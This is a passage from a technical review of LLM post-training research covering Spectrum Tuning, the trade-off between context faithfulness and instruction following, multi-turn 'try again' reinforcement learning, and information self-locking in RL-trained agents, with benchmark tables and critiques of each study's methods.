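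The direction of the change varies between models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that base models generally accepted a contradicting belief in the prompt at least as readily as their instruction-tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version agreed 18.1 per cent more often than the base model.

### The three aims of Spectrum Tuning

Retrieval tests have one right answer, which is in the text. Sorensen and colleagues studied tasks with many acceptable answers, where the prompt determines how likely each should be. Their post-training method, Spectrum Tuning (October 2025), has three aims.

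In-context steerability here means responding to any new information in the prompt, not just a stated perspective. For example, the model may have to predict a person's opinions from a few of their earlier answers. Output coverage means producing many different valid answers, such as a range of story ideas. Distributional alignment means giving each answer the right probability, so that a model asked to imitate a fair coin produces heads half the time.

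Sorensen and colleagues distinguish steerability, a model's ability to adjust its predictions to examples in a prompt, from the more familiar use of examples to bring out an ability the model already has. Instruction tuning made models worse at the first but left them able to do the second. On tasks that required steerability, accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in seven. On general tests of ability, it fell in two of 24 comparisons and rose in eight.

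### The Spectrum Suite dataset

The training data comes from Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. It contains about 50,100 sequences, each a description of a task followed by several examples from it. Many sequences record one person's choices. The largest task consists of votes on statements in online public consultations, and others include opinion surveys and film ratings. The rest of the suite includes random draws, such as coin flips and cards from a shuffled deck, and lists of interchangeable items, such as haiku and babies' names.

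The training set contains about 38,800 sequences. The test tasks come from separate sources, including the World Values Survey and a study of deliberation among UK residents, so a model can't do well just by remembering the training tasks.

### Training on one person's answers

Take an invented sequence about a traveller. The last column shows which text the model learns to predict.

| Part | Text | Counted in the loss |
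|---|---|---|
| Description | One traveller's answers to a survey | No |
| Input | How detailed should your itinerary be? | No |
| Output | Keep it open-ended | Yes |
| Input | Do you book restaurants in advance? | No |
| Output | No | Yes |

With $z$ for the description and $x_j$ and $y_j$ for the inputs and outputs, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j\mid z,x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_{j-1},y_{j-1},x_j).$$

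Each output also ends with a marker that counts in the loss, so the model learns where to stop. Sorensen and colleagues shuffle the examples within each sequence and train for one pass through the data. They omit the description from a fifth of the sequences and exclude the first output in those sequences from the loss, because the model has too little information to predict it.

The first answer in a sequence teaches coverage and alignment. Suppose that 60 per cent of travellers prefer an open-ended trip. The model has no information about this traveller yet, so its best prediction gives that answer a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of about 0.67. A collapsed model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of about 1.85, because it leaves a probability of only 0.01 for the answer that the other 40 per cent give.

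Training on a traveller's later answers teaches the model steerability. Suppose 20 per cent of travellers who want an open-ended trip book restaurants in advance, compared with 90 per cent of those who want a detailed plan. A model that ignores the first answer can only predict the overall rate of 48 per cent, with an average loss of 0.69, while one that uses it can predict 20 or 90 per cent and lower the loss to 0.43. The model can't substitute memory for the earlier answer, because its pretraining data contained no information about this traveller.

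Sorensen and colleagues kept the data the same and varied which tokens counted toward the loss, to see which mattered. Training on only the last output in each sequence more than halved the number of distinct valid answers the models gave from a description alone. Training on only the first output made them worse at using examples. Including the descriptions and inputs in the loss, along with the outputs, made them slightly worse on most measures. Annotation-anchored training similarly leaves its tags out of the SFT loss, but its aim is to preserve choices learned in pretraining.

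### Pretrained, instruction-tuned and Spectrum-tuned models

The table averages results over the Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B families. The steerability figures are relative to the Spectrum-tuned models. Coverage is the number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts. Alignment is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target probabilities, which is zero when the two distributions match.

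| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability: multiple-choice loss (lower is better) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| Steerability: multiple-choice accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Steerability: free-text loss (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Coverage: description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Coverage: description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
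| Alignment: divergence (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The gain in steerability is mostly in the probabilities the model assigns to answers. On the World Values Survey, the instruction-tuned Gemma chose the person's actual answer 40.4 per cent of the time and the Spectrum-tuned version 42.6 per cent. Their losses differed much more, at 4.10 and 1.36, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 2 and 26 per cent for the actual answer. The instruction-tuned model was therefore far too confident when it was wrong. A model can lower this loss by becoming less confident, even if it doesn't make better use of the examples.

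The improvement in coverage is clearer. When the models were given only a description, more than 70 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' answers were valid, but these were mostly repeats. The pretrained models gave varied answers, but less than 20 per cent were valid. More than 60 per cent of the Spectrum-tuned models' answers were valid, and about half of those were distinct. Even with the best sampling temperature for each model, the Spectrum-tuned version gave the most distinct valid answers in eight of nine settings.

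Spectrum Tuning improved alignment over the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and worsened it in one. Sorensen and colleagues state that instruction tuning raised the divergence on every task, but their figures show one exception. On a task about draws from an urn, the instruction-tuned Llama had a divergence of 0.086, compared with 0.124 for the pretrained one.

To test whether the choice of data mattered, Sorensen and colleagues trained some models on 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite and others on 3,900 sequences of ordinary test questions, with the same format and loss. Given only a description, the models trained on Spectrum data produced 21.8 distinct valid answers, compared with 12.7 for those trained on ordinary questions. The multiple-choice loss was 1.03 for both. The Spectrum data therefore improved coverage, but at this size there is little sign that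 it improved steerability.

### Replacing post-training or repairing it

Spectrum Tuning starts from the pretrained weights and takes only the initial values for two or three formatting tokens from the instruction-tuned model. In its standard form, it therefore replaces ordinary post-training and provides little evidence about whether an already post-trained model can recover.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested a variant relevant to repair, which started from the instruction-tuned weights instead. The number of distinct valid answers from a description rose from 11.7 to 33.4, the multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, and the divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for the standard method. Much of what instruction tuning had removed was therefore recoverable. The published comparison for this variant covers only the three aims, so it is unclear how much of the models' usefulness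 as assistants survived.

The standard version of Spectrum tuning produces poor assistants. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 40.7 per cent, compared with 80.6 per cent for the instruction-tuned Gemma. The corresponding scores for Llama were 37.7 and 79.3 per cent. Spectrum-tuned models also try to follow any description, however harmful. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that good chat and good coverage may conflict so fundamentally that developers need a separate model for each.

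The steerability tests resemble in-context feedback because the prompt contains the right answers to earlier questions when the model predicts the next one. But the prompt never contains the model's own wrong guesses. That difference could matter, because models in Gumaan's experiments tended to copy failed calls from the transcript.

### The cost to instruction following

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, measured the same conflict with more conventional data. They started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on ShareGPT conversations, and trained it further on summarisation and on questions about supplied passages. They measured faithfulness, meaning whether the answer is grounded in the passage. They checked whether short extracted answers appeared in the passage word for word, and used a separate model to judge summaries and full-sentence answers.

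Faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers rose from 0.43 to 0.82. The GPT-4-rated score for following open-ended instructions fell 37.9 per cent, from 0.79 to 0.49. Shorter answers may explain part of this drop. When Wu and colleagues looked only at answers whose length had changed little, the score fell by 22.0 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent in the unfiltered sample.

Training LLaMA-7B in the reverse order, first on the passage tasks and then on instruction data with the context-supplied examples removed, also did harm. It raised the model's instruction-following score from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55. Longer answers lost more faithfulness, but short ones lost a good deal too. This is direct evidence that training on instruction data without context can weaken a model's learned reliance on context.

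### Mixing the two kinds of data

The simplest remedy is to train on both kinds of data together. Wu and colleagues did this with Vicuna-7B, repeating the smaller datasets so that each contributed equally. In a second stage, called RESET, the mixed-data model wrote several answers to each of a sample of training prompts, using different sampling settings. Automatic judges scored the answers for task performance and for either instruction following or faithfulness, depending on the prompt. The researchers then trained the model for one more pass on the best answer to each prompt, 8,000 examples in all. A second version, RESET-S, sampled more answers, used a different judge for instruction following and kept only 2,000 examples.

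| Training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness: summaries and full sentences | Faithfulness: extracted answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Passage tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixed data | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed data, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed data, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Mixing alone avoided most of the damage to instruction following and kept nearly all the gain in faithfulness. RESET mainly improved faithfulness further. That extra gain is less certain, because the researchers used the same measures to select the training answers and to evaluate the result. The improvement extended to datasets absent from training, such as a set of Wikipedia summaries, but the researchers used the same measures there too.

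*Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, later separated the effects of training on examples with and without context, which instruction datasets usually combine. Models trained with supplied knowledge attended more to it and gave better-grounded answers, but relied less on knowledge stored in their weights. In the paper's 2025 version, the relevant passage comes directly before the target response, so the model learns to respond with the evidence in its context.

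A mixture can also include passages that contradict what the model knows, so that memory gives the wrong answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses such examples to strengthen reliance on retrieved documents. But *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that simple fine-tuning on such conflicts taught models shortcuts or damaged their knowledge. Some models still ignored the context, while others followed it even where they should have drawn on memory. The second error would be harmful with user feedback, since users are sometimes wrong. Training data for responding to feedback would therefore need both sound corrections that the model should accept and mistaken ones that it should reject.

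## Models that repeat a wrong answer after single-turn reinforcement learning

In most RL for reasoning, the model reads a problem and writes one answer, a program scores it, and the episode ends. The training prompts contain only a question, so they can't teach the model what to do with a correction. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that after this single-turn RL, models often repeat their answer when asked to try again.

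### Counting new answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter assistant, on mathematics problems with single-turn RL. They then gave it up to five turns on each test problem. After each wrong answer, they told it only that the answer was incorrect and that it should try again. In nearly 70 per cent of the problems that it failed in all five turns, it gave the same answer all five times.

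They also compared released RL-trained models with the models their developers had started from. The table shows the percentage of answers that were new. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is an older RL algorithm.

| RL method | Parameters | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0 | 65.7 |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0 | 15.4 |
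| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0 | 24.3 |

These before-and-after pairs are more direct evidence of what RL does than Jiang and colleagues' tests of finished models. RL makes repetition worse but is not the only cause, because the two smallest models already repeated themselves most of the time before RL. The exact percentages are hard to interpret. At least 20 per cent of the answers in a five-turn conversation are new, because the first one always is, so the 15.4 per cent must come from longer conversations or a different calculation.

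In one published example, a problem gives the letters of the alphabet values from a repeating pattern with one unknown, X, and the values of the letters in "numeric" add up to −1. Before single-turn RL, the model answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1. Afterward, it answered 2 five times, with almost the same reasoning each time.

The example also contains a grading error. The other six letters add up to −2, so X is 1. The untrained model gave this answer in its fourth turn, but the grading program marked it wrong, probably because the model wrote "X = 1" instead of just the number. After RL, the model wrote just the number. So some of the variety before training, and some of the accuracy gained from RL, may come from differences in formatting.

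### Why single-turn training does not reward revision

Let $x$ be a question, $a_1$ the model's first answer and $f$ a message that the answer is wrong. Single-turn RL adjusts $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability of an answer given the question. A revision comes from a different distribution, $\pi(a \mid x, a_1, f)$. No training prompt contains $a_1$ or $f$, so no reward depends on how the model revises. But the same weights produce both distributions, so training also changes the revisions. If RL makes one line of reasoning much more probable given the question alone, it probably does the same when the question comes with a failed attempt.

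Liu, Wang and colleagues connect repetition to low diversity through the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers are the same. If $q(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $H(q)$ is the entropy of the distribution, then

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)}.$$

The collision probability, which is the chance that two independently sampled answers match, is 0.5 for a model that divides its answers evenly between two options. If RL moves the split to 95 and 5 per cent, the collision probability rises to 0.905. The minimum rate of repetition rises as entropy falls.

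This argument assumes that the model draws every answer from the same distribution, regardless of the earlier conversation, so it doesn't explain why the model ignores feedback. If a wrong answer had a probability of about 93 per cent, such a model would give it all five times in 70 per cent of conversations. The model might also repeat itself because it copies from the transcript, as in Gumaan's experiments. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking the question five times, each in a new conversation. If the model repeated itself less often there, the transcript would be adding to the repetition. Liu, Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

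### Unary Feedback as Observation

Their remedy, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), turns an ordinary set of questions and answers into training conversations. The feedback is unary because it has only one possible value. When the model answers wrongly, the training program adds the answer and a message such as "try again" to the prompt, and the model answers again using the whole history. The episode ends when the model answers correctly or reaches the turn limit. The method requires only a way to check answers, without written criticism or worked solutions.

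The training algorithm is PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point and reinforces choices that do better than the estimate. The main experiment ran for 200 updates, each using eight problems with 16 conversations per problem.

The reward for an episode has two parts:

$$R = \gamma^{t}\,[\text{solved}] \;-\; \lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right).$$

Here $[\text{solved}]$ is 1 if the model finds the right answer and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the number of failed turns before the right answer, $T$ is the number of turns and $E$ is the number of different answers. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a right answer earns 1 on the first turn, 0.5 on the second and 0.0625 on the fifth. The second part is the repetition penalty. The paper doesn't give the penalty's weight $\lambda$, so the table uses 0.1 as an illustration. Each letter in the table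 stands for a different wrong answer.

| Five-turn episode | Reward for solving | Repetition penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, right answer | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| A, A, B, A, right answer | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, A, A, A | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The decay preserves the incentive to answer correctly on the first attempt. The penalty produces a training signal even on problems that the model never solves, because varied wrong answers earn more reward than repeated ones. But if $\lambda$ is larger than about 0.16, the total in the second row becomes negative, and a model that repeats itself before solving the problem earns less reward than one that gives five different wrong answers.

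Liu, Wang and colleagues compared this exponential decay with a linear one and with a constant reward. All three led to similar success rates, but the exponential decay reduced the number of attempts by about 10 per cent. The project's web page, *UFO*, reports that the share of non-repeated answers rose from 79.7 to 92.8 per cent during training. Some increase was to be expected because the penalty discourages repeated answers, and there is no comparison with a run without it.

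### Results on mathematics

The main test set, MMQ-Math, contains rewritten competition problems of the same kind as the training problems. The table gives the percentage of these problems that each model solved within five attempts.

| Model | Before RL | Single-turn RL | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
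| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 2.3 | 53.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 |

UFO led in every row. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced the share of unsolved problems from 20.3 to 11.5 per cent.

How much of this improvement comes from better use of feedback depends on how the single-turn models made their five attempts. The table's heading refers to five-turn success, but according to the description of the method, the single-turn baseline answered five times independently, without feedback. Independent attempts measure Pass@5, while UFO's score is 5-turn success. The paper's headline gain of up to 14 per cent comes from comparing these two different measures. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave all the models five turns with feedback, training with five or ten turns improved on single-turn training by just over 6 per cent in relative terms, or about 5 percentage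 points on a baseline of 80 to 90 per cent.

UFO apparently did not make the models' first answers worse. When the models had only one attempt, UFO had a small advantage according to the main text, but scores were similar according to an appendix.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether the feedback message mattered by training models over five turns with a blank in its place. Peak success was more than 8 per cent higher when the message was present in both training and testing. The message helped even though a model could in principle have managed without it, since a right answer always ended the episode and being asked to continue therefore meant that the last answer was wrong. Four wordings, from "Incorrect." to "Incorrect. Let's try again.", worked equally well.

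The effect of including the message in training but not at test time is less clear. This also improved performance over the blank condition according to the paper, but did not help according to the project page. If the project page is right, the benefit depends on the model reading the message at test time, which would be better evidence of responsiveness than a general improvement in reasoning.

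### Transfer and guessing among four options

Compared with single-turn RL, UFO training on mathematics also improved the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's five-attempt scores on tasks unlike its training problems. Its score rose from 32.0 to 40.8 per cent on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems, and from 19.5 to 26.6 per cent on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. UFO training on HotpotQA raised the HotpotQA score from 38.3 to 44.2 per cent, but lowered the scores on TheoremQA from 31.8 to 29.2 per cent and on GSM8K from 89.1 to 85.0 per cent.

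The largest gain after training on mathematics was on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, where the score rose from 66.8 to 85.2 per cent. But MMLU questions have only four options. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses five times, independently and at random. Each guess misses with probability 3/4, so its chance of success is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.76.$$

A model that also knows nothing but never repeats a guess always finds the right option by its fourth attempt, so it scores 100 per cent. The difference of 24 percentage points comes entirely from remembering which options it has tried. In the first version of the paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that five attempts theoretically guarantee success on MMLU and say they kept the setting for consistency with other work.

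By this standard, the single-turn model's 66.8 per cent is worse than independent random guessing, so it must have lost many points by repeating options it had already tried. The UFO model's 85.2 per cent is better than independent random guessing but well below what perfect elimination would achieve. A model with no knowledge would score 66.8 per cent if its five guesses covered about 2.7 of the four options on average, and 85.2 per cent if they covered about 3.4. The whole 18.4-point gain could therefore come from repeating fewer options, without any improvement in knowledge or reasoning.

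The habit transferred better to some benchmarks than to others. On GPQA, the same model scored 50.1 per cent after single-turn RL and 52.3 per cent after UFO. If the questions kept their usual four options, both scores are far below what blind guessing would achieve.

### No multi-turn advantage on GSM8K

A different group, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), reached the opposite conclusion in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They object that Pass@k and k-turn success are not comparable, because knowing that an earlier answer was wrong reduces uncertainty about the right one. The four-option example shows how large this effect can be. They therefore gave every model both tests, with eight attempts in each.

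Liu, Song and colleagues compared single-turn training with three multi-turn schemes. They started from the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but trained and tested it on GSM8K, using GRPO instead of PPO. After a wrong answer, the model received a fixed message that its answer was wrong or badly formatted and that it should reflect and try again.

| Scheme | Reward for an episode that ends in a right answer | Answers that training updates |
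|---|---|---|
| UACR | 1 | All of them |
| ULCR | 1 | The last one |
| UADR | Less for each extra turn | All of them |

In UADR, a right answer on turn $n$ earns a reward of $1/\log_2(n+1)$, which is 0.63 on the second turn and 0.39 on the fifth. This decay is much gentler than UFO's. None of the schemes penalises repetition.

The paper's charts show that all the models performed similarly over eight turns, so multi-turn training had no clear advantage there. On Pass@8, models trained with UACR and ULCR did noticeably worse than single-turn models, while those trained with UADR mostly avoided this drop.

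The test settings suggest a different reading of these results. Liu, Song and colleagues ran their tests at a temperature of zero, where eight independent attempts at a problem are practically identical, so Pass@8 is the same as single-attempt accuracy. The single-turn model scored about the same on Pass@8 as over eight turns, so seven further turns with feedback hardly improved on its first answer. This is the failure that Liu, Wang and colleagues describe. The models trained with UACR and ULCR had lower first-attempt accuracy but reached the same final level, so they must have been more responsive to feedback and corrected more of their errors.

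GSM8K also leaves little room for improvement. Even in the UFO experiments, which first trained this model on harder mathematics, its five-attempt GSM8K score rose only from 93.0 to 95.3 per cent. A small advantage on GSM8K could therefore accompany a larger one on harder problems.

### How the reward can weaken the first answer

The loss of first-attempt accuracy is still a drawback, and the reward design can explain it. Under UACR, an episode solved on the fourth turn gets the same reward as one solved on the first, and training reinforces the three earlier wrong answers along with the right one. ULCR avoids reinforcing those wrong answers, but it doesn't discourage a wrong first answer when a later one is right. A reward that declines with each turn favors a correct first answer, which fits the smaller loss under UADR and the absence of a clear loss under UFO.

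Later training methods assign credit to each attempt separately. *Learning to Correct* (2026) argues that one reward for the whole conversation mixes two signals that can conflict, one for answering correctly at first and one for correcting an error. It compares first attempts with other first attempts, and second attempts with other second attempts. It then adjusts the balance between them, because separate comparison alone favoured first attempts at the expense of correction. *ReAPO* (2026) also gives each attempt its own credit and applies it only to that attempt's tokens.

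Liu, Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little from multi-turn training. They call a task "complete information" if earlier attempts add almost nothing beyond the fact that the last answer was wrong. Mathematics is their main example, because a solver can redo the calculation from the beginning. They argue that a model doesn't need training on earlier attempts for such tasks. But a failed attempt with no useful information can still affect the next answer, for instance if the model copies it, and training may be necessary just to prevent this.

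The distinction does help explain why results differ between tasks. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write fast programs for graphics processors. Running such a program provides specific information about its faults and speed. Multi-turn RL clearly outperformed single-turn RL on this task, and the gap grew with the number of turns. The first attempt improved too, but it became much worse when the researchers stopped giving it credit for later attempts.

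### Two models tested with the same attempts

Chung, Du and Fu (2025) provide the cleanest comparison in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, which predates both papers. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PPO on about 8,000 mathematics questions. One copy had a single attempt at each question. The other had between one and five attempts, chosen at random, and its prompt stated how many remained. They then tested both copies on five mathematics benchmarks, allowing successive attempts with feedback. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of first-attempt errors that the second attempt fixed.

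| Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 42.3% | 43.2% | 1.6% |
| Multiple attempts | 45.6% | 52.5% | 12.7% |

The multi-attempt model fixed errors about eight times as often as the single-turn model. The objection of Liu, Song and colleagues does not apply here, because both models took the same sequential test. The multi-attempt model was trained without a declining reward or a repetition penalty, so neither is necessary for the effect. Most of the benefit came from the second attempt, and accuracy after four attempts was only 53.8 per cent.

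Chung and colleagues also report that the multi-attempt model was slightly more accurate on the first attempt, but that advantage is doubtful. It came from AIME and AMC, which have only a few dozen problems each, so a few more correct answers change the average. The single-attempt model did better on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which have hundreds of problems each. The multi-attempt model still kept most of its first-attempt ability, perhaps because about a fifth of its training questions allowed only one try.

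### Using feedback or avoiding repetition

Together, these experiments show that multi-turn training makes models better at correcting a wrong answer when told to try again, but not that the models work out why the answer was wrong. "Try again" contains no information about the error, so a model can use it only by ruling out an answer or rechecking its reasoning. Ruling out an answer counts as responsiveness as defined here, since it raises the chance that the next answer is right. But it is the simplest form of responsiveness, and a program that rejects repeated answers at inference can do the same without training.

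In one published conversation, the UFO model seems to have built each answer on the one before. It had to add up all positive integers $n$ for which $(n+18)/n$ is an integer. It first answered with 1 and 18, then listed all six divisors of 18, and finally added them to get 39. But this is a single example chosen to illustrate success, and the first two answers failed partly because they were lists instead of a sum.

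A control could show whether such cases are typical. Researchers could sample independent answers to each question, discard any that match the model's first wrong answer, and measure how often the first remaining answer is right. If the model's answer after "try again" is no more accurate than that, the model has only avoided repeating its mistake. None of the three studies includes this control.

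*VRL-Bench* (2026) tested three methods in which agents write down lessons from failed computer tasks, and compared them with retrying without any memory of the failure. None beat memory-free retry in every setting. One method improved the success rate in five of six settings but lowered it from 50 to 45 per cent in the sixth. *Seq@K* (2026) adds that a score for successive attempts can be interpreted only if researchers also state what feedback the model received. A score obtained with "try again" can't be compared directly with one obtained with an explanation or with no message.

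The training also leaves out mistaken feedback. UFO ends an episode as soon as the model answers correctly, so during training the request to try again always follows a wrong answer. A model can therefore learn to change its answer whenever it is asked to try again. That habit will do harm when a user rejects a correct answer, as it did in the chemistry model that Aneesh and colleagues tested. None of the multi-turn studies measured how often its models abandoned correct answers.

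### Training that began before the damage

Liu, Wang and colleagues and Chung and colleagues tested ways to prevent the problem, not to repair a model that already has it. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe UFO as a way for models to recover their ability to revise, and the first version of their paper refers to applying it on top of single-turn RL. According to their training settings, however, the single-turn and UFO runs both started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and differed in the maximum number of turns. The UFO model had never gone through the single-turn RL that made its counterpart repeat itself, and about 80 per cent of its answers were already new at the start of its training. Chung and colleagues likewise trained both of their models from the same pretrained checkpoint.

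The obvious repair experiment is to continue training the single-turn model, which repeats a single answer throughout 70 per cent of its failed conversations, with UFO. This could plausibly work because some of its other failed conversations contain more than one answer, and the repetition penalty would favour these even if every answer were wrong. But on problems where the model gives the same answer five times in every conversation, there would be no varied attempts for the penalty to reinforce. Those problems would need answers from another source or more informative feedback about the error.

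## Agents that stop seeking and using new evidence

In "try again" training, the model receives feedback after every wrong answer. An agent, a model that acts over many steps, often has to get its own feedback by asking a question or running a command. It can stop responding to feedback either by ignoring what it learns or by taking actions that give it no new information. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that RL can leave an agent weak at both seeking and using information even while its reward rises, a problem the paper calls information self-locking.

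### How poor questions and poor updating reinforce each other

Zou and colleagues divide an agent's behaviour into action selection, which determines what information it receives, and belief tracking, which is how it revises its view in response. In MediQ, one of their tests, the agent conducts a medical interview with a patient played by another language model. The agent first reads a short description of the patient and a question with four possible answers. It then alternates between asking the patient something and scoring each answer from 0 to 1. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, with no reward for individual steps.

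The researchers measured action selection by the number of new clinical facts in each reply, and belief tracking by how much the right answer's score rose relative to that of the strongest competing answer. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, with PPO, the reward rose, but belief tracking improved only a little and action selection levelled off or got worse.

Suppose a patient has numb feet, and the agent asks what medicines they take. The patient names isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug that can damage nerves. If the agent leaves its scores unchanged, its diagnosis is no better than if it had asked something the patient couldn't answer. Both questions then earn the same average reward, so RL does not make the useful one more probable. Conversely, if the agent asks only useless questions, careful and careless updating lead to the same diagnosis, so RL can't improve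 how it updates.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Let $i$ be the probability that the agent asks a useful question and $c$ the probability that it uses the reply properly. If it reaches the right diagnosis 90 per cent of the time when it does both and 40 per cent otherwise, its accuracy is

$$0.4 + 0.5\,i\,c.$$

When $i$ and $c$ are both 0.1, accuracy is 40.5 per cent, and raising either by 0.1 adds half a percentage point. When both are 0.8, accuracy is 72 per cent, and the same increase adds 4 points. Improving one skill therefore raises accuracy eight times as much when the other is at 0.8 as when it is at 0.1.

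Zou and colleagues tested one half of this loop by keeping the agent's questions and the replies fixed but replacing its updating with hand-written rules or a stronger model. Better questions then correlated much more strongly with reward. Since only the updating had changed, the agent's poor updating must have kept its good questions from leading to higher reward.

### Replacing the patient's replies with "Unknown"

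Zou and colleagues replaced every patient reply with "Unknown" to measure how much the final diagnosis depended on the interview. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Normal replies | All replies "Unknown" | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After RL | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Losing the replies did about half as much harm after RL as before. Belief consistency, a measure of how closely the agent sticks to its initial judgement, rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Zou and colleagues conclude that the agent had become more stubborn and relied more on the initial description.

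Without the patient's replies, accuracy in the first row is only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. RL then raised accuracy by 25 points without replies, but by only 19.75 points with normal replies. The agent must therefore have become much better at answering from the description alone.

An agent can seem stubborn simply because its first judgements have improved. A doctor who can diagnose more cases from the notes has less to gain from the interview, and is right to keep a correct first judgement. To distinguish this from a loss of responsiveness, researchers could look only at cases where the first judgement is wrong and the patient's reply contradicts it. If RL made the agent less likely to change its mind in those cases, the agent has become less responsive.

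The main results give Qwen a score of 50.50 per cent on MediQ after ordinary PPO, but the intervention experiment gives 61.00. The scores before training also differ, at 39.00 and 41.25 per cent. The paper doesn't explain either difference, though the intervention may have used another checkpoint, RL algorithm or test setup. The difference after training matters because the proposed remedy scores 61.25 per cent on this task, which is 10.75 points above the lower baseline but only 0.25 above the higher one.

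### How slowly a locked agent can escape

Theorem 3.4 in the paper defines the loop precisely. It measures action selection by how much more confident in the truth a reasoner who updates perfectly would become from the agent's questions. It measures belief tracking by the sum of all increases in the agent's own confidence in the truth. An agent is locked if both measures are below chosen thresholds.

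One RL update can improve a locked agent's action selection by at most an amount proportional to its current belief tracking. The update can improve belief tracking by at most an amount proportional to a weighted sum of the two abilities, so the weaker the agent is, the less it can gain from the next update.

Escape is therefore slow but not impossible. At best, ability grows like money at compound interest. If it can grow by at most a fraction $g$ per update, and small corrections are ignored, reaching the threshold takes at least

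$$\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{starting level}}$$

updates. An agent that starts at a tenth of the threshold and can improve by at most 1 per cent per update needs about 230. Zou and colleagues don't estimate the growth rate for a real model, so the theorem can't say how long any of their agents would stay locked.

The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The expected reward depends only on the agent's final confidence in the truth, and changes smoothly with it.
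- A small gain in confidence at one step has a limited effect on confidence later.
- The average harm from bad updating is the same whatever the agent asks.
- No single reply can help the agent by more than a fixed multiple of its current belief-tracking ability.
- No state that the agent can reach offers much more information than its questions usually obtain.

The theorem's result depends heavily on the assumption about single replies, which already limits how much a weak agent can learn from a good question. Suppose an agent asks an excellent question in one interview in a hundred and uses the reply well. Its average ability is low, but that one reply helps far more than you would expect from the average, and RL often learns from such rare successes. The theorem can cover this case only by using a very large multiple, which makes its limit on progress weak.

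The proof also treats training updates to how the agent asks questions as separate from updates to how it uses the answers. In a real model, both depend on the same weights, so an update to one can change the other. The proof is therefore better suited to explaining why the reward signal can be weak than to predicting when training will fail.

### Labels for individual steps

The proposed remedy, AREW (short for advantage reweighting), labels individual steps as well as rewarding the final result. A question gets +1 if it elicits useful information and −1 if the patient can't answer it or the agent has already asked it. In most tasks, the label for an update depends on whether the agent's confidence in the right answer rose. A label of 0 makes no adjustment to a step.

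MediQ uses a different rule for updates. After an informative reply, the update gets +1 if the agent changed the scores at least as much as it would have if the reply had been "unknown". This rewards the agent for reacting to information, whether or not the scores move in the right direction. The agent must learn the right direction from the final reward.

AREW then adjusts each step's advantage. If a conversation has $P$ positive and $N$ negative labels, the new advantage is

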